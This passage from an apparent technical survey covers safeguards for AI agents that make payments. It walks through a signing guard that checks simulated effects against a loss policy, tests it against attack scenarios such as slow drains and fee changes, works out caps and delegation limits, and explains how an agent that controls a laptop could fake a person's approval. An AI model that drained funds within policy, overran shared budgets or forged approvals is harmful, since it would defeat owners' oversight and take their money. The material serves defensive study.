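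For the $4,200 invoice, Δ is −4,200 and π is 4,200, so both *L* and *V* are zero and the payment passes. If the token charged a 1% fee in the simulation, the supplier would receive $4,158. *L* and *V* would each be $42, and the allowance would be 0.03 × 42 + 25 = $26.26, so the guard would refuse the payment.

Prices come from an oracle, a service that reports market prices, and may be slightly wrong. The guard therefore assumes each true price could be anywhere within 0.5% of the reported one. It uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of mathematical conditions has a solution, to look for prices in this band that would break the policy. If the solver proves there are none, the policy holds for every price in the band. Otherwise, the guard refuses the transaction and reports the prices that would break the policy. Ghosh acknowledges that this policy does not strictly need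 a solver, since the worst case always has each price at one end of its band. The solver is more useful when the rules are more complicated, for example when the prices of two assets tend to move together.

The guard then turns the simulated effects into conditions. The wallet may not spend more than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99% of the simulated amount, which allows a tolerance *τ* of 1%. Other tracked balances may not fall. Payees must receive at least the amount the guard credited, withdrawal permissions may not exceed their simulated size, and owners must stay the same.

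Before signing, the solver also checks the policy against every result that would meet these conditions, at every price in the band. If the 1% tolerance allows a violation, the guard repeats the check with no tolerance. If that also fails, the guard refuses to sign.

### The treasury agent's trade

In the simulation, the treasury agent sells 25,000 USDC and receives 9.95 WETH. At the nominal price of $2,500, the WETH is worth $24,875, so the trade costs $125. The trade costs the company the most when the USDC it sells is at its highest price ($1.005) and the WETH it receives is at its lowest ($2,487.50).

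1. At these prices, the simulated trade loses 25,125 − 9.95 × 2,487.50 = $374.
2. The allowance is 0.03 × 25,125 + 25 = $779, so the simulated trade passes.
3. With the 1% tolerance, the wallet must receive at least 0.99 × 9.95 = 9.8505 WETH.
4. If it receives exactly that, the loss at the worst prices is 25,125 − 9.8505 × 2,487.50 = $622. This is also below $779, so the guard signs.

If a small price movement reduces the agent's proceeds to 9.90 WETH, the trade goes through. If the trader with 117,000 USDC trades first, the agent would receive only about 9.5 WETH, so the transaction reverts. The company keeps its 25,000 USDC but still pays the network fee. Without the condition, it would have lost about $1,250 at the nominal price.

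The session budget can make the conditions stricter. Suppose the agent has already lost $4,500 in this session. Losing another $622 would exceed the $5,000 limit, so the guard removes the tolerance. The worst-case loss is then $374, which is within the limit. But the wallet must now receive the full 9.95 WETH, so even a tiny price movement against the company makes the trade fail.

### What the theorem guarantees

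Ghosh's soundness theorem starts from the solver's result that every outcome meeting the conditions satisfies the value policy. If the guarded transaction then executes without reverting, its actual effects satisfy the policy at every price in the band. Approved payees have received at least the credited amounts, the withdrawal permissions covered by the conditions are within their caps, and the company still owns its contracts. This holds whatever changed on the blockchain between simulation and execution.

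The wallet records its balances, carries out the agent's calls and compares the new balances with the conditions, all within one transaction, so nobody else's transaction can come in between. A completed transaction must therefore have met every condition. The wallet may end up with more than the minimum, but this cannot break a policy that the minimum satisfies, because each extra dollar it keeps lowers *L* by $1 and the allowance by at most three cents.

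The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- The guard works correctly, and the agent cannot sign without it.
- The wallet contract tests the conditions correctly.
- The contracts of the tracked tokens report balances truthfully.
- The true price of each asset is within the band.
- The policy reflects what the owner wants.

A stale price shows how much the fourth assumption matters. If WETH had fallen to $2,400 while the oracle still reported $2,500, a trade returning 9.8505 WETH would meet every condition but still cost the company $1,359.

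Even when all five assumptions hold, the guarantee does not cover assets that the guard does not track, such as most collectibles. It also does not cover permissions that the agent gives by signing a message off the blockchain, because the wallet never executes such a message. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft proposal to build similar conditions into Ethereum, describes limits that apply to any design of this kind. Someone who already has permission to withdraw tokens can use it in a separate transaction, which does not carry the company's conditions. A transfer to another blockchain finishes on that blockchain, after the test on the first one is over.

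EIP-7906 would let a contract inspect every balance, storage value and program that a transaction changed, so the test would no longer need a list of tracked assets. Forshtat and colleagues warn against taking reference values from anything the transaction can alter. For example, if the test looked up the WETH price during execution, the agent's own calls could move that price first. Ghosh's design largely avoids this problem because the guard fixes the minimum amounts before signing.

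### The 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on a simulated blockchain with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The test suite has 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of honest task, with ten variants of each. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence in place, more than $1 reached an attacker or left circulation, or the wallet lost ownership of its vault. This definition does not refer to the guard's policy, so the system could not score well just by following its own rules.

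| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Honest scenarios passed (of 120) | Total lost to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check, without conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without payee checks | 121 (86.4%) | 117 (97.5%) | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

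The nine attacks that succeeded against the full system were all slow drains, in which each trade lost an amount the policy allowed.

Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved drift. Simulation with a policy check prevented none of them, and the allowlist prevented ten. In those ten, an attacker replaced the program of a pool that was not on the allowlist. If the company had approved that pool earlier, the allowlist would not have blocked the attack.

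With Proof-Gated Signing, none of the 50 produced a gain for the attacker, and 40 transactions reverted. Ten of those 40 were payments in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee to between 30% and 90% after the check. Only the test of what the payee received caught these ten, and Ghosh had added it after an audit of the first version.

In the other ten drift scenarios, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a sandwich attack that would satisfy them. No such attack was profitable, so the trades went through normally. Without the guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. Ghosh attributes this result to the tight tolerance and the pool's 0.3% fee, which the attacker has to pay twice, and notes that the result depends on the sizes of the pool and the trade.

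The treasury agent's trade would leave an attacker some profit after fees. The attacker could put about 25,300 USDC into the pool first and still leave the agent its 9.8505 WETH. This would earn roughly $250, and two fees of 0.3% would take about $150. The remaining $100 or so comes out of the loss the company accepted when it set a 1% tolerance.

Ghosh designed both the system and the test suite, so the overall rate of 93.6% is weak evidence of how the system would perform against attacks in general. The rate would fall if the suite had another family of slow drains and rise if it had another fee attack. The results for each kind of attack are more informative because they show which condition stops which attack. A second run reproduced all 1,300 results, which confirms only that the software behaves consistently. The contracts were simplified, the oracle's prices never changed, and the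 tests included no real thefts. Ghosh suggests a new set of attacks written by people who have not seen the guard.

### Honest trades that fail

The extra tests cost little. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and the median honest transaction's gas use rose from 89,900 units to 131,000. With ether at $2,500, Ghosh estimates that this adds $0.10 when fees are low and $3.08 when the network is fairly busy. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds per decision and at most 0.51 seconds, though a connection to a remote blockchain server would add to this.

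Refused trades are likely to be the larger drawback. The three honest scenarios that failed were all trades of about $100,000 to $117,000 in a small pool. These trades cost 2.2% to 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but the guard refused them because it calculates each trade's cost at the worst prices in the band.

For a $100,000 trade, the formulas give a narrow limit. If both prices are off by 0.5% in the wrong direction, the apparent loss grows by about one percentage point, so the guard rejects trades that really cost more than about 2%. The 1% tolerance lowers that limit by another point, so a trade that costs more than about 1.1% can pass only with no tolerance. The large trades that passed in Ghosh's tests cost 1.1% to 1.9%, so most of them probably had no tolerance. They succeeded in scripted scenarios where nobody else moved the price before they executed, and many would probably revert on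 a live exchange.

Even with the full tolerance, some honest trades will fail. In Canidio and Pahari's data, a 1% tolerance would have been more than enough for most trades, but 7% of them often landed more than 1% from their average price. A larger tolerance lets more of these trades through, but it also lets a sandwich attacker take more. A company that rarely trades could reasonably keep the tolerance small and retry after a failure, while one that must convert currency by a deadline may have to accept a worse price.

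The session budget also blocks some honest transactions, because it counts ordinary fees as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random honest transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Of the 17 that failed, the budget blocked nine, in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Another four were expensive trades, and four were invalid requests that would have failed anyway. In these sessions, pool prices returned to the oracle's price after each transaction. When they did not, only 155 passed. Ghosh proposes a budget that grows with trading volume, which would reduce these refusals but also raise the amount an attacker could drain in a busy session.

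An attacker can delay the agent by repeatedly moving a price or changing a fee so that its transactions fail the conditions and revert. The company pays a network fee each time and may miss a payment date, but its losses stay within the limits.

### Similar checks in wallets

Two widely used wallets already attach conditions to transactions. MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* describes an option that reverts a transaction if the result does not match the preview. The option also defends against contracts that detect a simulation and behave harmlessly until the real execution. The preview is then wrong from the start, but a check at execution still catches the difference. On Solana, the Phantom wallet adds "Guard Instructions" that stop a transaction if its result differs materially from the preview (Berger, *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse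 Protocol*).

Both wallets compare the result with an approved preview, whereas Proof-Gated Signing also compares it with the owner's policy. If a misled agent proposes a payment to a thief and the preview shows that payment accurately, the result will match and the payment will go through. A company that lets an agent use one of these wallets still needs a guard to check the preview against the mandate.

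### Card and bank payments

Card and bank payments have no equivalent of the atomic revert. A bank cannot transfer money, check whether the supplier delivered the goods, and undo the transfer in the same step if the supplier did not. The payer can only seek a refund or dispute the payment later, and either may fail.

The fixed limits carry over well to payments outside the blockchain because, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes, a rules engine can check them there. A domestic bank transfer of $4,200 can also change less between the check and execution, because the order fixes the amount and the receiving account. The session budget works the same way, provided every payment passes through the guard or the bank keeps the total.

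The terms of an online purchase can change before the payment order exists. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of ten open-source browser agents in which web pages could change between an agent's plan and its action. A shopping agent might check a price of $40 and then click "buy" after it has risen to $400. The payment companies can prevent this if the approval names the exact purchase, as AP2's closed mandates do. A card with a $50 limit would also stop the payment, whatever the page showed.

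Rechecking just before acting helps less when the agent does it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks in which a file or a response from another service could change after an agent had checked it. Three defences together, including monitoring for changes and merging tools, reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. If a bank or merchant enforces the agreed terms when it processes the payment, there is no gap between check and payment for those terms.

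For currency trades, the company needs a promise from its broker or bank. With a limit order, the broker must trade only at a given rate or better, and with a firm quote, the bank commits to its rate for a short time. Either can serve the same purpose as the 9.8505 WETH minimum, but the company has to trust the institution to honour it.

Transactions with several steps are riskier because one step can succeed and the next fail. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, reports an example from a working wallet agent. An exchange's documentation said that one action cancelled and replaced an order in a single step. When the exchange rejected the replacement, it still cancelled the old order, leaving the user with no order. A guard for such transactions has to check each step separately and assume that the sequence may stop at any point.

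It also has to deal with payments whose outcome is unknown. In another of Yin's cases, the agent reported that a swap of 200 USDT, a dollar stablecoin, had failed when it had gone through, and a retry repeated the swap. Yin's remedy is to check the outcome before retrying and to have the receiving system act only once on repeated copies of the same request. Banks and card processors can do this if every retry carries the original payment's reference number. If the treasury agent's connection drops while it is paying the $4,200 invoice, it can resend the request with the same number, and the bank will return the result of the first payment instead of sending another $4,200.

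## Over-broad delegation and losses within the rules

A company can lose money even when the guard works perfectly, because the guard approves every payment the mandate allows. Delegation is over-broad when it gives the agent more authority than its task needs, and the amount the company can lose this way depends on the size of that excess. Over-broad delegation violates the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 and *Minimal Oversight* (2026) quotes as "operate using the least set of privileges necessary".

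Suppose the treasury agent's invoices come to about $60,000 a month. Its authority could be too wide in six respects:

| Dimension | Example of excess | What the excess permits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $20,000 a day for $60,000 of invoices a month | Up to $620,000 over December, or the whole balance |
| Time | Expiry on 31 December, last invoice due on the 18th | Thirteen more days of payments |
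| Payees | Former suppliers still on the list | Payments to firms the company no longer uses |
| Actions | Currency conversion, though every invoice is in dollars | Trades at bad rates |
| Number of holders | Three sub-agents, each with its own $20,000 cap | $60,000 a day |
| Right to pass authority on | Sub-agents may appoint further agents | A number of holders that nobody at the company chose |

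Ten days of payments at the $20,000 daily cap would empty the $200,000 account. This excess in amount is easy to miss because the daily cap is small compared with the balance. A second cap of $70,000 a month would leave room for every genuine invoice and keep the other $130,000 out of reach of invoice payments.

### The worst case under a cap

Suppose an attacker takes over the agent, or the agent keeps repeating a mistake, and the company revokes its authority after a time *T*. Each holder of authority may spend *D* in every fixed window of length *w*, and *k* holders have separate caps. If the misuse touches *n* windows, it covers at least *n* − 2 of them completely, because only the first and last can be partial. So (*n* − 2)*w* < *T*, which means that *n* is at most ⌈*T*/*w*⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The most that can leave the account is therefore

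*k* × *D* × (⌈*T*/*w*⌉ + 1)

or the balance, if that is smaller.

The treasury agent's mandate counts payments over any 24 hours. If its cap reset at midnight instead, a few minutes of misuse around midnight could use two days' caps and take $40,000. Misuse lasting 36 hours from late Monday evening could use three days' caps and take up to $60,000. If three sub-agents each had a copy of the cap, the loss could reach $180,000, or 90% of the company's money.

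A rolling window, such as "any 24 hours", removes the "+ 1" because ⌈*T*/*w*⌉ windows of length *w* can cover a period of length *T*. Sharing one counter among all holders removes the factor *k*.

| Arrangement of the $20,000 cap | Minutes around midnight | 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, reset at midnight | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| One holder, rolling window | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Three holders, separate caps, reset at midnight | $120,000 | $180,000 |
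| Three holders, separate caps, rolling window | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Three holders, one shared counter, rolling window | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Fixed windows are common in real products. The payments company Stripe starts all date-based intervals for its card limits at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in California in winter. According to Base, the smart contract behind Coinbase's spend permissions resets the total spent to zero when a new period begins. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* uses the term "rolling windows" for the same contract, but a total that resets at a set time is a fixed window in the sense used here. A company that relies on such a limit should check what happens around the reset.

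The time *T* runs until the revocation takes effect, which may be later than when someone orders it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, warns that this delay can occur when a task is disconnected, and recommends short-lived grants for high-risk permissions. A short expiry also limits *T* when nobody has noticed the problem.

The formula gives the amount that leaves the account, but the final loss may be smaller. A listed supplier that receives the same payment twice will probably return the second. If a thief controls one of the listed addresses, the company will probably get nothing back.

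### A drain in small steps

For currency conversions, the loss budget serves the same purpose as the daily cap. Ghosh tested the budget against a slow drain, the one kind of attack that Proof-Gated Signing failed to prevent. A misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps at a pool that paid out 98.5% of a fair quote. The swaps passed because each lost about 1.8% in total, less than the 3% the policy allowed.

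In nine of the ten variants, the $5,000 session budget limited the attacker's total gain to between $4,530 and $4,760. In the tenth, the first swap exceeded the limit for a single transaction, so the guard refused it. Without a guard, the attacker gained $5,700 to $10,800. This comparison understates the budget's effect because the script stopped after a set number of swaps. A real attacker facing no guard could have continued until the wallet was nearly empty.

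The totals stayed below $5,000 because the guard calculates possible losses at the worst prices within its 0.5% margin of error. If the treasury agent made $25,000 trades that each lost 1.8%, ten would lose $4,500. The guard would refuse the eleventh because it could lose another $698 at the worst prices.

A stricter limit per trade would risk blocking honest large trades, some of which cost as much as 1.9% in the same tests and still passed. In a smaller set of tests, a language model that reviewed the transactions one at a time prevented none of five slow drains. The static allowlist stopped them, but only because the pool was not on it. The same drain through an approved exchange would have passed.

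The budget limits losses only within a single session, because the guard's running total of losses resets to zero when a new session starts. If an employee opened one session every working day and nobody noticed the losses for twenty days, the company could lose close to $100,000 without exceeding the budget in any session. A second budget that carries over between sessions, for example $10,000 a month, would stop the losses at that amount.

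A weekly report of average trading costs could also reveal the drain. The treasury agent's simulated trade cost 0.5%, so a run of trades at 1.8% on one exchange would stand out, though a single trade at that rate would look like bad luck.

### Passing authority to other agents

An agent with a large task may delegate parts of it to sub-agents. The basic safeguard is CapScope's narrowing rule, which lets a sub-agent receive only a subset of its parent's authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* states this as four conditions: the sub-agent's permissions must lie within the parent's, its scope must lie within the parent's, its budget must not exceed what the parent has left, and its authority must end no later than the parent's.

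An agent should not be the one to narrow the mandate it passes to a sub-agent, since a misled agent could make that mandate too broad. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure computes each sub-agent's scope as the overlap between the parent's scope and the scope of the sub-agent's role. Budget ceilings can only fall along the delegation chain. *AESP*, the browser-based payment protocol, also requires a person to sign each sub-agent's certificate and policy, and allows at most five levels of delegation. A parent agent cannot approve a request from its sub-agent, because every such request goes to the person at the top of the chain.

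Narrowing requires a way to tell which of two scopes is smaller. Amounts, dates and lists of addresses are easy to compare, but it is harder to tell whether "stationery" lies within "office supplies". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) leaves such comparisons to each field of use. A company can avoid the difficulty by delegating only in terms of addresses, amounts and dates.

Narrowing an agent's scope, even perfectly, does not protect a budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that two agents with copies of one scope can each spend the same last dollar. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents cannot prevent this if each checks only its own spending.

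Heng also tested whether telling agents their combined total is enough to keep them within a shared limit. Teams of three agents worked on a task from the benchmark TeamBench, with 20 command runs allowed per team. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five attempts, using about three times the allowed number of runs. Teams that could see the live count still exceeded it in four of five. When the software around the models kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five attempts per condition is a small sample, but the limit in the last condition does not depend on the sample, because the software blocks the extra run whatever the agents decide.

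### One counter or several

A system can enforce a shared budget with a single ledger that every payment must go through, or with fixed shares that add up to the total. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegated payments, uses a ledger. In its example, two payments of $4,000 arrive at the same moment when only $5,000 of the agent's monthly allowance remains. The ledger handles them one after the other, so only $1,000 is left for the second payment, which then needs a person's approval.

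Fixed shares work without a ledger, but they leave money unused. If the company divided the $20,000 cap among three sub-agents, each would have about $6,667 and could pay one $5,000 invoice. The fourth $5,000 invoice of the day would fail, even though the sub-agents would have $5,000 left in total.

A ledger can keep total spending under a cap and still let one agent take a disproportionate share. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, reports a test in which four sub-agents shared a $0.05 cap on paid model calls. They stayed within the cap, spending $0.04 in total, but requests were served in order of arrival and one sub-agent got 11 of the 23 calls. A misled sub-agent could use up a payment budget in the same way and leave the others unable to pay genuine invoices. A smaller cap for each sub-agent within the shared total would reduce this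 risk.

The ledger also has to be reachable. If the connection between two payment systems fails, they cannot both keep spending from the same undivided budget without risking an overrun. Zhu and Wang prove that a system that must keep paying while disconnected needs a share of the budget reserved for it.

Lost messages can cause an overrun even after a correct division. In Zhu and Wang's example, a budget covers two payments, one each for workers A and B:

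1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller waits, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's share to the pool.
4. B receives that share and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through, which makes three.

Waiting longer does not solve this, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same to the controller. Like ToolFence, Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps A's share reserved until there is proof of the outcome. If no proof arrives, the share stays reserved permanently.

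In the worst-case formula, *k* is the number of separate counters, and a single agent can have several. If the treasury agent had a company card, a bank login and a smart-contract wallet, each with a limit of $20,000 a day, it could spend $60,000 a day even though each provider enforced its own limit correctly.

A single service can also have separate counters. A Coinbase spend permission covers one spender and one token, so a company that pays in both dollar and euro stablecoins needs two permissions, each with its own allowance. Every permission also contains a random value that distinguishes it from others with the same terms, so a company that accidentally approved the same allowance twice could double the limit.

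*AESP* avoids the problem among agents that use it. It reserves a sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and deducts every payment by the sub-agent from the parent's budget too. Together, the sub-agents cannot spend more than the first agent's limits, however many there are. The protocol does not limit spending from a card or bank account outside it.

### Cloudflare Wallets

Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) explains that a person funds an Account Wallet and creates Virtual Wallets for agents, which spend from the account through an access key. The owner can give each Virtual Wallet an allowance, a list of permitted merchants and a maximum transaction size. Fortune (2026) calls these guardrails optional, so if an owner sets none, only the balance limits what an agent can spend.

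In one of Papper's examples, a company gives every employee $100 a week for AI services, each through a separate Virtual Wallet. Each wallet's spending is counted separately, so 50 employees can spend up to $5,000 a week in total. If the allowance resets on a fixed day, which Papper does not specify, they could spend $10,000 within minutes by using one week's allowance just before the reset and the next week's just after. The shared limit is the balance of the Account Wallet. If the company puts in $5,000 and refills it only after reviewing the spending, it cannot lose more than $5,000 between refills.

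InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* reports that Cloudflare had not said publicly whether several simultaneous payments could each be approved before any of them counted against the allowance. It adds that the controls cannot express rules that connect one payment with another, such as a ban on paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. A company that needs such rules has to enforce them in its own guard.

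So far, these concerns are about a plan. At the announcement, customers could only reserve a name for their wallet. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that Monetization Gateway, the matching service for sellers, was in closed beta for eligible US buyers and sellers at the end of September.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

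The usual objection to narrow mandates is that they prevent an agent from doing its job. Mao and colleagues write that loose spending policies permit large unauthorised transactions, while strict ones interfere with legitimate work. They favour permissions tied to a narrow task over standing authority across a whole wallet.

Some evidence supports the objection. In Ghosh's sessions of honest transactions, the loss budget refused 4.5% of the transactions. For a treasury, a refusal is a nuisance if someone can check the trade the same day, but a serious problem if the trade had a deadline. The refusals happened because the budget was too small for the volume of trade, which the company could predict from its own records.

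The budget Ghosh suggests, which grows with volume, would help, but it also needs a fixed ceiling. Suppose the guard allowed total losses of $1,000 plus 1% of everything traded. Honest trades that cost 0.5% would never reach the limit. An attacker who took 1.8% of each trade would reach it after $125,000 of trades, with $2,250 lost. But an attacker who took 0.9% of each trade would never reach it, and could continue for as long as the agent kept trading.

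Some limits do not block any legitimate work. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one alternative recipient for each payment, in case of a correction, and allows at most one correction in total. In this case the 12-unit payment should go to its alternative recipient, but the guard cannot find out which correction is right before the payments are due.

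For this correction to go through, a cap on the total amount sent to alternative recipients must be at least 12 units. A compromised agent could then pay the 12 units to the old recipient and send all three 4-unit payments to their alternatives, so all 24 units would go to the wrong recipients. If the rule instead allows one payment of any size to an alternative recipient, at most 16 units can go to the wrong recipients, from the 12-unit payment and one 4-unit payment.

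Both rules, including the stricter one, let the agent complete every plan the payer approved. Without extra information, no rule can reduce the worst-case loss below 16, because an attacker can always carry out a complete plan that was approved but is not the current one. On larger batches, the stricter rule lowered the worst-case loss by about 10% to 17% in two sets of adapted payment data and by 2.7% in a third. It makes no difference when all the payments are the same size.

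The simplest tight limit is a small prefunded balance. The company moves money into a separate wallet for the agent, which can lose no more than that amount, provided it has no credit and no access to other accounts. The balance also limits combined spending. If three sub-agents pay from one wallet, they cannot together spend more than it holds, even if they all pay at once.

Papper argues that such limits give agents more freedom, because an owner has less reason to worry about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000. The argument is convincing for an agent that tries out online services at a few cents each, since $10 pays for hundreds of attempts. The owner can then let the agent pay anyone, which would be reckless with a large balance.

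The protection depends on how the company refills the wallet. An automatic transfer whenever the balance runs low would let the agent drain the main account in instalments. If the refill is daily, the worst-case formula applies again, with *D* as the size of the refill and *k* equal to 1. The company should top the wallet up to a set level instead of adding a set amount, so that unused money doesn't pile up during quiet weeks.

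For the treasury agent, prefunding would suit invoices better than conversions. At $60,000 a month, invoices average about $2,000 a day, so a wallet topped up to $10,000 each morning would cover most days. Three invoices of $4,200 on the same day would exceed that balance, and the third would wait until the next morning or until an employee added money. A $25,000 conversion would need two and a half times the wallet's usual balance, but the company could fund the wallet for that trade and move the proceeds out afterwards.

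## Human approval that the agent cannot supply

Some legitimate payments, such as an $8,000 invoice or the first invoice from a new supplier, will fall outside the treasury agent's mandate. The guard could refer these to an employee and let the signer act only after the employee approves. An approval then overrides the mandate's limits, so an attacker who can fake an approval can bypass them.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval that protects the principal. A compromised agent must not be able to produce it, and it must cover exactly the transaction that executes. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat window fails the first condition, because the agent can write in that window too. An approval of "the agent's next payment" fails the second, because the agent can still choose which payment comes next.

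### Dynamic linking

The second condition already applies to many electronic payments in Europe. When a bank has to confirm a payer's identity for a remote payment, EU law requires "dynamic linking" of the confirmation to the payment. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates the code. If an employee approves $4,200 to a supplier and malicious software changes the amount to $42,000, the bank has to reject the code.

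The rule also requires banks to protect the integrity of what the payer sees. A code tied to a specific payment gives little protection if the screen shows the payer a different one.

The European Banking Authority has said that banks may include part of the payee's account number in the code, or none of it, as long as the code still meets these requirements. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. Read literally, this would let a code stay valid if someone swapped the amounts for two suppliers, since the total and the payees would be the same. An approval for an agent's payments should therefore cover each payee's amount separately.

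Approving only the amount and payee is also not enough for some of the treasury agent's transactions. A currency conversion needs a minimum amount to receive, and a blockchain transaction may give someone permission to withdraw tokens later.

### Why approval needs a separate device

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", examines the first condition mathematically. Its model has a person, a service that waits for the person's approval, and a platform, the computer between them. For the treasury, these could be the employee, a guard on its own machine, and the employee's laptop. The model assumes that the agent has taken over the laptop completely.

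A protocol is a set of rules for the messages these three exchange. A useful one needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol and the person approves a message *m*, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding:** the service accepts an approval of *m* only if the person saw a request for *m* and approved it.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can have both properties if everything between the person and the service passes through the platform. The proof is by impersonation:

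1. Take any complete protocol. It specifies how the employee responds to each message.
2. The agent runs a copy of those instructions on the laptop. The employee starts with no secret, and everything the guard sends them arrives through the laptop, so the copy can know everything the employee would know.
3. When the guard asks for approval of a payment, the agent passes the request to the copy and has it answer yes.
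4. The guard receives exactly the messages it would receive if the employee had approved. Because the protocol is complete, the guard has to accept.
5. The employee never saw the request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

Longer codes or extra security questions do not help, because the copy can answer those too. The theorem does not cover a password that the employee and the company agreed on in person, since the employee then starts with a secret. But the agent would learn the password as soon as the employee typed it on the laptop, and could use it to approve a different payment.

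The theorem describes the worst case. An agent that can read email but does not control the laptop may be unable to fake a particular approval. But the company would then rely on limits to the agent's access, which can change whenever someone connects another tool.

### The channels a trusted device must provide

The solution is to have the person approve on a trusted device, which signs the approval. Whether it works depends on how it communicates with the person and the service. Breckenridge and colleagues call a channel authentic if the agent cannot forge or alter messages on it, and confidential if the agent cannot read them. They prove that a secure protocol exists if and only if the device meets both of these requirements:

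- **With the person:** the channel from the device to the person is confidential, or the channel from the person to the device is authentic.
- **With the service:** the channel from the service to the device is confidential, or the channel from the device to the service is authentic.

The agent can impersonate the person to the device if the first requirement fails, and the device to the service if the second fails.

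An employee can approve a payment in either of two practical ways. If the agent cannot read the device's screen, the device can show the payment with a fresh random code, which the employee types into the laptop. The device signs the payment only if the code matches the one it created for that payment. If the agent cannot fake input to the device, the employee can confirm the payment there.

An approval button needs a trustworthy screen beside it, because pressing the button approves whatever payment the device is about to sign. Without the screen, the laptop could show one payment while the device signs another.

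To meet the second requirement, the guard needs proof that the public key it uses to check approvals belongs to the device and not to the agent. An attestation from the device's manufacturer can provide this proof.

An employee who is tired of approving payments might also try to hand the job to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues call a device's protection "weak" if it works only when the employee doesn't try this, and "strong" if it works even when they do. Strong protection requires a key that even the device's owner cannot copy. The employee can still approve a payment without reading it, but cannot later blame the agent. The model assumes that the agent cannot physically press a button.

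### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these requirements to common ways of approving a login or a payment.

| Method | Main reason for the result | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | The agent may be able to read the message, and the code goes through the laptop | None |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | It never shows the payment, and its secret first appears on the laptop's screen | None |
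| Security key without a screen | It cannot show what it signs | None |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | The service gets no proof that the key belongs to the genuine app | None |
| World's proof-of-personhood app | The proof does not cover the text on the screen, and software could imitate the tap | None |
| Bank card reader with a screen and keypad | The owner could leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN | Weak |
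| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | It shows the transaction and has an attested key that cannot leave it | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with purpose-built software | The same | Strong |
| Phone with purpose-built software | The same, if the phone's operating system is intact | Strong |

The plain security key fails because it can prove that someone touched it, but not which payment that person meant to approve, even though its own key is well protected. A hardware wallet has the necessary screen and buttons, but it also needs an app that provides the attested key. Breckenridge and colleagues found no existing Ledger app that does this, so they wrote one.

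That app is part of Countersign, their prototype, which also runs on Android phones and iPhones. On Android, it works as follows:

1. During enrolment, the phone generates a signing key in secure hardware. It sends the service the public key with an attestation that the private key cannot leave the hardware and needs a fingerprint or similar check for each use.
2. When a request arrives, the app displays it and blocks other apps from drawing over the screen.
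3. The person approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs exactly the text on the screen.
4. The service checks the signature. It also checks a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified.

Google's statement relies on checks made at startup, so it does not rule out an attacker taking over the phone's operating system later. The iPhone version has to assume that the operating system is intact, because Apple does not attest to its integrity. The Ledger version avoids the problem because the screen and buttons belong to a separate device on which the agent cannot run code.

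If Countersign replaced emailed codes, a misled agent could at most make a request appear on the person's device. The company would still have to enrol the device over a connection the agent does not control. Countersign has no backup for the key, because the agent could get a copy, so an employee who loses the phone has to enrol another one.

### Binding the approval to the effect

A trusted device solves only part of the problem if the guard sends it a vague request. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that binds each approval to the complete effect of a transaction. If the treasury used it for the $8,000 invoice, the process would be:

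1. **Canonical description.** The agent requests the payment. The gateway rewrites the request in a fixed format, Δ, that includes the recipient, the amount, every other detail and an expiry time. It then computes a hash *h* = H(Δ). The agent may add an explanation, but this is not part of Δ.
2. **Trusted card.** The gateway creates an approval card from Δ and shows it on the employee's phone. The card does not pass through the agent.
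3. **Signed digest.** If the employee approves, the phone signs a challenge built from *h*, an identifier for this approval and a random number. The signing key is a passkey, a private key stored for the employee's use on the phone.
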